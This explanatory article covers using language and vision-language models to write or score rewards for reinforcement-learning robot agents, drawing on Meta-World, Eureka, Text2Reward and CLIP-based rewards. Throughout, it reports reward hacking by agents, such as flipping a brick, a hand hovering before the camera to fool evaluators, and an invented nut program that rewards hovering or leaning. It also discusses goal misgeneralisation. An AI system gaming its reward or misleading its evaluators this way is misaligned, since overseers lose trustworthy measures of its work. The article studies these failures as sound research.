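# Using pretrained language models to give reinforcement-learning agents their goals

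## What it means to give a learning agent its goal through a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and learns to act in ways that increase its total reward over time. Whoever builds the agent has to supply the rule that computes the reward. This rule is easy to write for a board game, since the game has a winner, but hard for most other tasks, because the builder must turn an ordinary idea like "tidy the room" into a calculation on data from sensors or a simulator.

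One response is to use a pretrained language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video as well as text. Such models learn from huge collections of human writing and pictures, and they handle ordinary ideas fairly well. The builder writes the goal as a sentence, and the model turns it into something the agent can learn from. But the agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes instead of pursuing the goal the sentence describes.

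### A nut, a peg and a number

In "assembly", one of fifty tasks in the benchmark that *Meta-World* (2019) introduced, a simulated robot arm has to put a nut on a peg. According to *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), the arm's controller receives 39 numbers at every step. They give the gripper's position and how far open it is, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same readings from the previous step, and the location of the goal. The controller returns four numbers, three for the direction to move the gripper and one for the fingers.

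The part that turns the 39 numbers into the four is the policy. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a function that gives, for each state of the environment, the probability of each possible action. The reward function returns a number $r_t$ for what the arm did at step $t$. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

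Here $T$ is the last step of an attempt, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes.

Many agents also have a critic, or value function, which learns to estimate how much reward is still to come from a given situation. Moving towards the nut can then count as progress before the agent has received any reward. After each step, training moves the estimate for the previous situation towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new situation. An agent may also have a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action (for example, that the nut will slip if the fingers close here). The agent can then use these predictions to try out movements before making them.

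The critic and the policy both learn from the reward. If the reward function defines "on the peg" incorrectly, no other part of the agent will correct the error.

### Where a hand-written reward goes wrong

The obvious rule gives a reward of 1 when the nut is on the peg and 0 otherwise. This rule is accurate, but an agent often learns nothing from it on a task like this one. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only the finished stack and started each attempt with both bricks on the table, the arm made no progress, because random movements almost never grasp a brick and then stack it.

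So designers reward partial progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Popov and colleagues gave 0.125 for reaching (fingers around the brick's position), 0.25 for grasping (brick at least 3 cm above the table), and 1 for a finished stack. With the grasping reward alone, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding the reaching reward sped this up, but the arm still learned nothing beyond grasping. It learned the whole task from that start only when they added rewards that rose smoothly as the brick neared its destination.

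The *Meta-World* reward for putting the nut on the peg shows how much geometry the word "on" leaves unstated. It gives up to 10 points, two for closing the gripper properly around the nut and eight for where the nut is. Most of the eight depend on how close the nut is to a target whose height falls as the nut nears the peg, which steers the arm into bringing the nut in from above. The designer also had to anticipate that the nut might tilt, and added a factor that reduces the reward when it does.

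The benchmark's first set of such rewards worked less well. McLean and colleagues recount that its makers wrote a single six-stage reward, for carrying an object over a wall, and produced the others by deleting stages. For some tasks, no amount of optimising the resulting reward would produce a policy that succeeded often. The designers replaced these rewards with fifty mostly separate functions, and could add conditions to each until a standard training algorithm could learn from it. That algorithm then reached roughly 90 per cent success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Experts can therefore write good rewards by hand, but here they had to tune fifty functions, in a simulator that already had a reliable test of success.

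Popov and colleagues list the failures they saw while tuning their reward. In one version, the arm learned a grip that was useless for stacking. In another, it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. A rough calculation with their published values shows how this can happen. The arm received reward at every step, so with 100 steps left, an arm that just holds the brick collects a total of 25. An arm that lets go, earns nothing for ten steps and then has a stack collects 90. If a failed attempt earns nothing, trying to stack earns more on average than holding only if the arm succeeds more than about 28 per cent of the time, and an arm early in training doesn't succeed that often.

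Their third failure is a standard example of reward hacking, which means earning high reward by behaviour the designer did not want. The arm flipped the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. A reply in the paper's online discussion adds that the arm received a fixed reward for getting that face above 3 cm. The designers had reasoned that the face could be that high only if the arm was holding the brick. But turning the brick upside down also puts its bottom face on top, without any lifting. The programmed reward went up while the true reward (what the designers wanted measured) stayed at zero.

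Krakovna and colleagues' fix is to also require that the top face be above the bottom one and that the bottom face line up with the brick below. They point out that a weak learning algorithm might never have found the trick. The reward therefore has to be more exact when the learner is better.

Goal misgeneralisation is a different fault, in which the agent learns a goal that fits the training rewards but differs from the intended one in new situations. It can happen even when the reward is right. If the peg always stood on the left during training, "carry the nut to the left" and "put the nut on the peg" earned the same reward. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, explains why agents that plan are exposed to this. Such an agent checks a plan against its critic, because the reward function gives no reward until the agent has acted.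 Training shapes the critic to match the reward in familiar situations, so the critic may misjudge a really novel plan. The reward will correct the critic afterwards, which is too late if the plan did lasting damage.

Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug. He thinks the human brain also runs reinforcement learning, and that its built-in reward function would rate the drug highly. Many people still avoid it because they have learned to see it as bad for them. Some addicts even take medicines that change how the drug or alcohol affects them, which amounts to editing their own reward function. Most of us would approve, but a programmer who had written that reward function and was counting on it to steer the agent would have lost control of the outcome.

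### Recognising what people mean and acting as people do

A language model seems like a remedy for brick-flipping. Nobody would call the flipped brick stacked, and a VLM trained on many captioned pictures may not label it stacked either, even if no one has listed the positions of the brick's faces. The hoped-for benefit, called the human-concept advantage, is that a pretrained model already has concepts close to ours and so interprets a goal stated in words as people mean it.

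In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed that a reward model learn what to achieve from a user's feedback, while an ordinary reinforcement learner works out how to achieve it. They assumed that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, given that machine learning already copes with fuzzy concepts such as the difference between cats and dogs. They also assumed that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. With a pretrained model, much of the learning about human concepts has happened before the user gives any feedback.

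Everyday experience with chatbots makes the hope seem better founded than it is, because chatbots mostly respond to requests as a reasonable person would. They do so through two separate abilities. The model can recognise what people mean, in the sense that it can determine whether a description or a picture fits a sentence, and it can also imitate people. Byrnes describes how directly pretraining produces this imitation. When the next letter in the training text is "a", the model learns to output "a" in that context. It therefore learns to reproduce the human writing in its training data without needing a reward, and it picks up much of ordinary human conduct as well as grammar.

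A reinforcement learner finds its behaviour by searching for reward rather than by imitating people. If a language model judges that behaviour against a goal stated in words, the learner benefits from the model's ability to recognise when the goal has been met, but it may not learn to act as people do. A person asked to put a nut on a peg would not sweep the other parts onto the floor on the way, even if nobody had forbidden it, and a system that imitated people would tend not to either. A robot arm trained by reinforcement learning might learn to sweep them aside if its judge receives only a picture and the question "is the nut on the peg?", because that question puts no limit on how the nut got there.

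An evaluator can also understand a goal and still misjudge whether the agent has achieved it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using feedback from human evaluators. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators knew what grasping was, but they couldn't tell from their view of the scene that the hand wasn't doing it, so training rewarded the hovering. I expect a VLM with the same view would do no better, and VLMs also make mistakes of their own.

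The contrast between the two abilities is a matter of degree. Developers also train chatbots with reinforcement learning, and in April 2025 Byrnes saw small but increasing amounts of bad behaviour where that training aimed at performance. Likewise, a reinforcement-learning agent keeps some of the imitation if a language model picks its steps, or if its policy starts as a copy of human behaviour. How much it keeps depends on where the language model is used and how long the reward search runs.

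### Two proposals for using what a model has learned

Some researchers would welcome an end to the imitation. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that copying people makes agents competent up to a limit, and that agents will exceed it only by learning from the results of their own actions. Silver worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence.

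Silver and Sutton object that current rewards often come from an expert who approves or rejects an answer without seeing what comes of it. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which arise from the environment, such as exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. A person's report that a cake tasted good also counts, because the person has eaten the cake. Users could not direct an agent that had one fixed reward signal, so Silver and Sutton sketch a way to choose among signals. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number as the reward. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user asks to get fitter, or it might be the user's exam results if they ask for help learning Spanish.

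The network is then adjusted according to the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the grounded signals below it, so that a little human input directs a lot of independent learning. They also expect it to catch mistakes. For example, signs of human concern would change a paperclip-making agent's reward before it had used up the Earth's resources, though they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes thinks a sufficiently capable agent could hack any reward such a network could choose.

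The sketch takes up a few paragraphs and leaves the network unspecified. A pretrained language model is a natural candidate, since the network has to translate a user's words into a choice of measurements. It would fit a little awkwardly with the rest of the paper, though. A model that rates a plan before anyone has carried it out makes the kind of advance judgement that Silver and Sutton want to leave behind. One that examines the nut after the attempt is closer to what they have in mind.

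A 2024 proposal called goal selection from learned knowledge would not use rewards to set the goal. Rewards convey a goal by marking examples of it, and a learner can draw the wrong lesson from any set of examples. According to the proposal, a system learns more from prediction, because each prediction is checked against a detailed record of what happened, while a reward is a single number. Designers would therefore let the system learn its concepts by whatever method works, then find the concept they want among them and make it the goal.

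The simplest of several ways to do the last step is to write the goal into the instructions of an agent built on a language model. Another is to locate a concept and the planning process inside a network and connect the two. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes a version for agents with a critic, which Byrnes calls his "plan for mediocre alignment". Engineers stop training a capable agent, get it to represent something like "human flourishing", record its internal activity, and set the critic to rate that activity highly.

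All of this requires a training process that people can stop at the right moment and a way to tell that they have found the right concept. The concept can also drift if the network keeps learning. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* discusses no longer updating an agent's desires after some point. The reasoning is that fitting the desires more closely to the reward also fits them to the reward's flaws.

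The strict form of the proposal excludes any scheme that uses the chosen concept to assign rewards, because the learner would then be forming its goal from instances again. Most working systems are hybrids of this kind. They take the concept from a pretrained model and then train a policy against it, so both reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation remain possible.

### Five places to attach the model

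A builder can use the language model at several points, and the choice determines what comes under optimisation pressure. In the table, optimisation pressure means how hard training or planning searches for behaviour that scores well.

| Role of the language model | When the agent or its builder consults it | What it receives | Where the optimisation pressure falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of reward code | Before training, and between runs if the builder wants a revision | The task in words, the variables the simulator offers, sometimes results of earlier runs | On the finished program; the model itself is out of the loop while the policy trains |
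| Scorer | During training, at each step or after each attempt | Images or video of the behaviour, and the goal sentence | Directly on the model's score |
| Source of comparisons, or critic | On batches of recorded behaviour, or whenever the agent needs a value estimate | Pairs of images or clips, or a sequence of frames, with the goal | On a reward model that learned from the comparisons, or on the value estimates |
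| Interpreter of instructions | At the start of a task and between its steps | The instruction, often with a description of the scene and of the available skills | Mostly on whatever test decides that a step is complete |
| World model | Each time the agent plans or practises on predicted experience | The present situation and a candidate action | On the predictions, through the search for actions with good predicted results |

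*ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to produce "reward machines", small automata that reward the agent as it moves from one stage of a task to the next, and tests them on Meta-World tasks, including the one with the nut and the peg. The agent also receives a separate reward for success, so a badly designed stage can mislead it without replacing the real goal. Mistakes in a reward program at least don't change during training, and a person can read the code before the arm trains on it.

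A scorer produces no such text to read. *MVR* (2026) bases rewards on how well video of the arm matches prompts such as "a robot gripper unplugging a peg sideways". If the model wrongly matches a video to the prompt, the policy gets the same reward as for a real success, and training includes many attempts in which this can happen.

A language model acting as an interpreter turns the goal sentence into instructions. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) pairs the description "The gold nut goes on the gold peg" with a two-step plan: grasp the gold nut, then place it at the gold peg. The plan is correct but doesn't specify how to detect that the nut has been placed, so a separate reward or success test is needed. A world model can do harm even when the agent isn't trained on its predictions. A planner that compares a thousand candidate movements and picks the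 one with the best predicted result will tend to favor movements whose results the model overestimates.

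## Having the language model write the reward function as code

The fifty *Meta-World* reward functions that experts tuned by hand are short programs, and language models are good at writing programs. A builder can therefore describe a task in a sentence and ask a language model to write the reward function as code. The agent trains with that code, and the language model is not used again until the training run is over.

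### From a sentence to a trained agent

The language model needs a description of the task and a list of the simulator's variables. It can't write a reward for "put the nut on the peg" without knowing which of the simulator's 39 numbers describe the nut. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses one model call to read a description of the system and match each number to a name. Another call takes these names and the task, and writes several candidate reward functions in Python. The procedure then runs each candidate, checks that its output has the right shape and type, and returns any errors to the model for correction.

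These checks catch programs that crash. A program that rewards the arm for flipping the brick over would pass them all.

An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy using the program as its reward function. The builder collects the results, which may be a success rate, a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, or a person's comments on a video. The language model receives these results along with the old program and writes a new one. Training uses most of the computation, because the builder has to train an agent to find out what behavior a program produces.

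The early systems gave the model less freedom than this. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, fixed the form of the reward in advance and had GPT-4 fill in its settings:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each term $r_i$ measures the gap between the robot's state $s$ or action $a$ and a target $\psi_i$, such as the difference between its body height and the height the user wants. The function $n_i$ turns the gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and $w_i$ sets how much the penalty counts. One model call describes the desired motion in English by completing a template, and another converts the description into code that sets the targets and weights. The robot uses a planner instead of a trained policy. At every step, the planner searches for the next few movements that maximise the reward.

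Yu and colleagues tested this method on 17 tasks, nine for a simulated four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a five-fingered hand. It solved 90 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent for a system in which the language model could only combine ready-made skills. Some instructions required everyday knowledge. For example, one said that it was early morning and that the robot should head towards the sun, so the system had to turn the robot east.

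Without the English description, a model asked to open a drawer often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but left out the partial reward for moving the hand toward the handle. On a real robot, the planner found movements that were too dynamic for the hardware, so the researchers added a reward term for slow, steady motion.

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) described the environment to GPT-4 as a set of Python classes and let it write any program as the reward function, instead of filling in a fixed formula. The program could include conditions that change the reward from one stage of a task to the next. Running the code and returning the errors to the model cut the share of faulty programs from 10 per cent to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks from *Meta-World* and a similar benchmark, agents trained on the generated code did about as well as, or better than,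 agents trained on expert-written rewards. The comparison slightly favoured the expert rewards, because Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings for them.

For six movements without an expert reward, such as a backflip, success rates were between 94 and 100 per cent. The researchers judged success themselves by watching the recordings.

One of the six was an instruction for a four-legged robot called Ant to lie down. The robot didn't lie the way up the user wanted, because the instruction didn't specify which side should face the floor. After watching the video, the user described the problem in plain words, and the model wrote a reward that produced the right posture. The user didn't need access to the code, although in this experiment the researchers played the user.

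In a door-opening task, the expert's reward had a final stage for steadying the door, which the generated program left out. As a result, the agent learned faster and completed the task in a slightly different way. Xie and colleagues count this among the cases where generated code beat the expert's, which is fair unless the user wanted the door to stay still.

### Eureka and the score it starts from

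The best-known system of this kind, *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), added a large search. It gave GPT-4 the environment's source code with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs, and the system trained a policy on each, then graded the policies with a separate task score, $F$. The system gave the best program back to GPT-4 with a report on its training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 variations. Each search had five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 programs.

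The report lists the task score and the value of each reward component at intervals during training. If the component for turning an object hardly changed, for instance, the model can give it more weight or replace its formula. When Ma and colleagues included only the task score in the report, average performance on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka against expert-written rewards on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. It matched or beat them on all nine tasks from one benchmark and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks from another. According to the abstract, Eureka "outperforms" the experts on 83 per cent of tasks, but that figure matches these 24 of 29 and so appears to include ties. Ma and colleagues also used Eureka to train a simulated hand to spin a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to arbitrary positions, and then to move through the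 sequence of positions that makes up a spin. A hand trained on the whole sequence from the start couldn't complete one turn.

These are strong results, but they depend on $F$. In the paper's formal statement, the aim is to find the program $R$ that maximises

$$F\big(\mathcal{A}(R)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that comes out of training on $R$. People wrote $F$, and it came with the benchmark. For the two-handed tasks it is a test that returns 1 if the task is done and 0 if it isn't. Eureka therefore starts with a working definition of success and looks for a reward that makes success easier to learn.

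Popov and colleagues did this kind of shaping by hand for their Lego bricks. Eureka automates that work, evidently well, but it doesn't have to define "stacked". If one of its 400 programs led an arm to flip the brick, a sound task score $F$ would give that policy nothing, and the search would discard the program. If $F$ contained a mistake, the search would instead favor programs whose policies exploit it.

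Other findings in the paper fit this reading. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few that correlated negatively still performed much better than the experts'. These few can be accepted as better shaping rewards because there is a trusted task score; without one, the negative correlation would be a reason to investigate. Eureka also improved on expert rewards when it started from them. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward.

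They also acknowledge that $F$ may not match what people want and that many tasks have no such score. In another test, they replaced the numerical report with comments from a person who watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change. They then showed 20 people a video of the resulting runner and a video of the runner from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, which was slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

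### Comparing the behaviour with the request

Later work has tried to make the search more efficient and its results closer to what users ask for. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short subtasks. According to the paper, earlier methods treat the task as a whole, which makes the programs complicated and often requires human feedback or a long search.

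In *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model compares videos of the robot, taken from several angles, with the user's request after each training run and describes what is still wrong. The system stores this description with the program and the policy, so that it can return to an earlier program if a revision makes the movement worse. When the budget runs out, it chooses the policy whose description best fits the request, without using a task score written by people.

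The researchers compared ROOT with five earlier methods on seven simulated tasks, using Claude 4.5 Sonnet to write all the code. Five of the tasks require a particular way of moving, such as a trot, in which the robot's diagonally opposite legs move together. For each of these five, the table gives a video model's rating, out of 5, of how well the movement fits the request, and an accuracy figure that the researchers computed from the simulator.

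| Requested movement | Language to Rewards | Text2Reward | Eureka | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 4.61; 9.8% | 4.50; 78.1% | 4.67; 79.6% | 4.67; 86.8% |
| Pace | 4.39; 13.7% | 4.39; 77.5% | 4.56; 74.9% | 4.50; 78.4% |
| Canter | 2.22; 1.4% | 2.72; 67.8% | 2.78; 0.8% | 3.61; 70.5% |
| Sideways crab-crawl | 3.67; 32.3% | 2.72; 65.2% | 2.56; 1.8% | 4.44; 47.7% |
| Spider-like creep | 3.56; 35.0% | 3.56; 15.9% | 2.06; 1.0% | 3.89; 35.5% |

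Eureka did well on the trot and the pace but failed almost completely on the other three, as measured by the simulator. All the methods used a much newer language model than the original Eureka did, so a model that writes better code was not enough on its own to make the behaviour match the request. ROOT's video rating averaged 4.14 over all seven tasks, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier method.

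The two measures often disagree. The video model rated the trot from Language to Rewards nearly perfect, but the simulator gave it 9.8 per cent. This may be partly because the simulator's score multiplies survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so a neat trot at the wrong speed gets a low score. On the crab-crawl, the two measures ranked ROOT and Text2Reward in opposite orders. The video ratings may also overrate ROOT, because it used a video model's criticism throughout its search. Human evaluators preferred ROOT's results in 51 to 63 per cent of paired comparisons, and the lower figure is barely above chance.

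In medicine, an agent may score well on the stated outcome while choosing poor treatments. *medR* (2026) had several language models write reward code from open-ended clinical prompts, for agents that learn treatment decisions from clinical data. With GPT-5's code for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the agent scored 0.73 for survival and 0.50 for clinical competence. *medR* infers that the agent raised survival through inefficient or unsafe amounts of intervention. *medR* proposes a competing method, so the comparison is not neutral, but the pattern is what one would expect from a reward that counts survival and penalizes treatment too little.

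### Programs that check pictures

All the programs so far read positions and angles from a simulator. In a real workshop the input is a camera image, and something has to find the nut in the image before a program can measure its position. *Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM to write programs that do both.

In one method, GPT-4 receives a picture of the starting situation and another of the finished task, and is asked what the task is and which steps lead there. It then writes one program to find each relevant object and another to check whether each step is complete. For a grid game where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, the programs recognise the key by its colour and number of corners. They count the key as collected when it disappears from the picture, and the door as open when its shape changes from a square to a narrow rectangle.

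Before any training, an automatic test ran the programs on two recordings of an expert and 100 recordings of random behaviour. A program passed if it reported success in both expert recordings and in at most a small share of the random ones. The test was necessary because the VLM often got the programs wrong. It failed 11 times before it could find an M-shaped block, and six times before it could tell whether blocks were in bowls. A person also had to assemble the finished pieces into one reward function.

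The agent solved a version of the key-and-door game when it received these rewards in addition to the game's own reward for finishing, but not with the finishing reward alone. For three tasks with a more complex robot arm, Venuto and colleagues did not train an agent. They checked only that the programs gave higher rewards to more skilled policies, which is an easier test to pass than successfully training an agent.

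The test can miss flaws in a program because its recordings show random behaviour, which seldom earns reward without achieving the goal. Training, however, favours any behaviour that earns reward. In the grid game, the key leaves the picture only when the agent takes it, but a camera above a real table would also lose sight of the key if the arm moved in front of it. If the program rewarded the key's disappearance, the arm could learn to block the view, much as the simulated hand fooled human evaluators by hovering between its object and the camera.

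Colour and shape are also an unreliable basis for recognising objects. Shadows and overlapping objects caused errors, and Venuto and colleagues note that the robot in *Meta-World* is nearly the same colour as the objects it handles. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) describe hand-written rewards that track coloured pixels as fragile. A VLM uses its knowledge of keys and doors to choose the colours and shapes, but the program it writes contains only those colours and shapes.

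### A reward program for the nut and the peg

An invented example shows how this loss happens. Suppose the peg is 10 cm tall and 2 cm thick, and the nut is a flat ring 8 cm across and 1 cm thick. A language model might write the following program, which the simulator runs at every step.

```python
def reward(gripper, nut, peg_top):      # positions in metres
    reach  = 1 - min(distance(gripper, nut) / 0.3, 1)
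    carry  = 1 - min(sideways_distance(nut, peg_top) / 0.3, 1)
    placed = (sideways_distance(nut, peg_top) < 0.03
              and abs(nut.height - peg_top.height) < 0.03)
    return reach + 2 * carry + 10 * placed
```

The arm gets up to one point for having its gripper near the nut and up to two for having the nut in line with the peg. It gets ten more when the centre of the nut is within 3 cm of the top of the peg, horizontally and vertically. The program looks reasonable and would pass every test for errors.

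An arm that holds the nut 1 cm above the peg meets all the conditions and collects 13 points at every step. If it lowers the nut over the peg and lets it slide down to the table, the nut comes to rest more than 9 cm below the top of the peg. The condition for `placed` is then false, and the arm gets at most 3 points. Training on this program would teach the arm to hover and avoid finishing the job.

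The obvious repair is to require that the nut be well below the top:

```python
    placed = (sideways_distance(nut, peg_top) < 0.03
              and nut.height < peg_top.height - 0.02)
```

Hovering now fails, but the arm can stand the nut on its edge and press its flat face against the side of the peg. The centre of the nut is then 1.5 cm from the middle of the peg (1 cm for half the peg and 0.5 cm for half the nut's thickness) and 4 cm above the table. This meets both conditions even though the peg doesn't pass through the hole, so the arm gets 12.9 points a step. Threading the nut properly would get it 13. Over 100 steps the difference is 10 points, which is less than the arm loses if threading takes two steps longer. Threading probably does take that much longer, because the arm has to lift the nut over the peg and line up the hole.

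Adding another condition, that the nut must lie level, would rule this out. The *Meta-World* designers also had to deal with tilting. With that condition added, the arm would thread the nut but never let go of it, because `reach` rewards the gripper for staying close. Fixing that takes yet another condition. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that every shaping term added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

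Mathematics can remove some of these problems. Let $\Phi(s)$ stand for the partial credit in state $s$, here `reach + 2 * carry`. Instead of giving the arm $\Phi$ at every step, the program can give it the discounted change, $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. Over an attempt of $T$ steps nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

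If $\Phi$ is set to zero at the end of the attempt, the total shaping reward depends only on where the arm started, so the arm gains nothing by lingering next to the nut. *LocusRL* (2026) notes that this kind of shaping, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policies unchanged under certain conditions, a result that dates from 1999.

Here, "best" means best for the rest of the reward, which is the ten points for `placed`. With the second version of the `placed` test, a nut leaning on the peg still earns all ten. The theorem guarantees that badly chosen hints won't change which policies are best, but it doesn't correct a wrong definition of success. Eureka also separated the two, with people supplying the definition and the model supplying the hints.

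### What a reviewer can catch

A VLM might well recognise from a picture that the leaning nut isn't on the peg, but this design doesn't consult one during training. The language model's understanding of "on" shapes the program when the model writes it, and after that the reward depends only on two inequalities. Byrnes's objection that programmers write reward functions in code and not in natural language therefore fully applies to this design, even though the builder wrote only a sentence.

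Fixed code has the advantage of giving the same reward for the same state throughout training. It also takes very little compute to run, whereas querying a large model at every step would slow training down. And a person can check the code for mistakes before the agent can exploit them.

Someone who reads the first nut program carefully could notice that a nut at the foot of the peg doesn't count as placed. They could also spot missing terms, such as the approach to the drawer handle, and weights that make waiting earn more reward than finishing. A rough calculation like the one for the held brick is often enough to catch bad weights. The reviewer can also run the program on a few made-up states, such as a nut above the peg, beside it and around it, and compare the rewards. This takes seconds and would expose the problem with the hovering nut.

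The leaning nut is harder to spot because no single line of the program shows the fault. The reviewer has to imagine it by considering the program together with the shape of the nut. Omissions are also easy to miss. If the simulator doesn't report the positions of the other parts on the table, the model can't write a penalty for sweeping them onto the floor, and a reviewer who checks each line against the goal sentence will find nothing wrong.

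Watching the trained agent catches much of what reading the program misses, as it did with the robot that lay down the wrong way up. A numerical report like Eureka's would show `placed` rising steadily as the arm learned to lean the nut against the peg, and unless the task score was stricter than the program, the language model would have no sign that anything was wrong. A video would probably show the problem. However, finding each mistake this way takes a complete training run, and a viewer can only object to what the camera shows.

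Review gets even harder when the reward program relies on other software. *RLAR* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. Its system designs a reward function for each request and builds up a library of tools for doing so. The paper reports that these rewards resist two common tricks, padding an answer and adding superficial formatting. It also names "readme hacking" as a possible weakness, because the system depends on most of the descriptions in the software repositories it uses being trustworthy. Someone who read only the final reward function could not tell whether one of those descriptions was false.

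## Having a vision-language model score what the agent has done

A builder can try to avoid mistakes like the leaning nut by keeping a VLM in the training loop and using its score for each picture or video as the reward. The builder then doesn't have to work out which measurements make a nut count as "on" the peg. But the agent's training now depends directly on how well the VLM can recognise a nut on the peg using only what the camera shows.

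### Pictures and sentences in one space

Early versions of this idea used CLIP, a 2021 model with two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Each list is a vector, an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. CLIP's developers trained the networks together on captioned images, so that an image's arrow points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's arrow and away from those of other captions. The angle between an image's arrow and a sentence's arrow then indicates how well the two match.

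Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this angle into a reward. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector for the current picture and $\mathbf{g}$ is the vector for the goal sentence, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$R_{\text{CLIP}} = \frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\|\mathbf{g}\|\,\|\mathbf{x}\|}$$

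The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a CLIP vector had only three numbers, measuring how much a picture or sentence is about a humanoid robot, kneeling, and an odd background. (The numbers in a real CLIP vector have no such simple meanings.) Let "a humanoid robot kneeling" be $\mathbf{g} = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$. A picture of a robot kneeling in front of an odd background is $(0.6, 0.48, 0.64)$, and a picture of a robot standing in front of a plain one is $(1, 0, 0)$. All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine between two of them is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The kneeling robot gets $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.48 = 0.768$, and the standing robot gets 0.8. The standing robot scores higher despite its wrong pose because the odd background lowers the kneeling robot's cosine.

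Rocamonde and colleagues' remedy uses another sentence, the baseline prompt, which describes the scene without the goal. Here it would be "a humanoid robot", with the vector $\mathbf{b} = (1, 0, 0)$. After scaling all vectors to length 1, the reward becomes

$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\,\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{x} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{g}\,\big\|^2$$

where $L$ is the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, and $\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{x}$ is the point on that line closest to the picture's vector. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the projection counts, and $\alpha = 0$ gives back the plain cosine. In the example, the kneeling picture lands 92 per cent of the way from the baseline to the goal, while the standing picture stays at the baseline. With $\alpha = 1$ their rewards are 0.999 and 0.8, so the right pose now wins.

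The projection keeps only how far the picture has moved from "a humanoid robot" towards "a humanoid robot kneeling". This removes the background, but it also tends to remove anything else the goal sentence doesn't mention. If the robot broke a lamp while kneeling down, most of the lamp's effect on the vector would probably disappear too. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may miss relevant information, so they treat $\alpha$ as a setting to tune. Most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

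### The experiments of 2023

Rocamonde and colleagues started with two standard exercises, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill. With CLIP's rewards, agents learned to balance the pole every time. They failed to learn the hill task with the simulator's usual line drawing, but succeeded once the researchers added textures that made the scene look like a car on a real mountain.

The main test used a simulated humanoid robot and eight poses, each described in one sentence. One of the researchers judged the attempts, counting each as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The robot learned to kneel, sit in the lotus position, stand up, raise its arms and do the splits, succeeding in every attempt. It managed "hands on hips" in 64 per cent of attempts, and never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. The researchers suspect that the robot's round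 feet may make standing on one leg impossible. They attribute the other two failures to CLIP, since a robot with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing.

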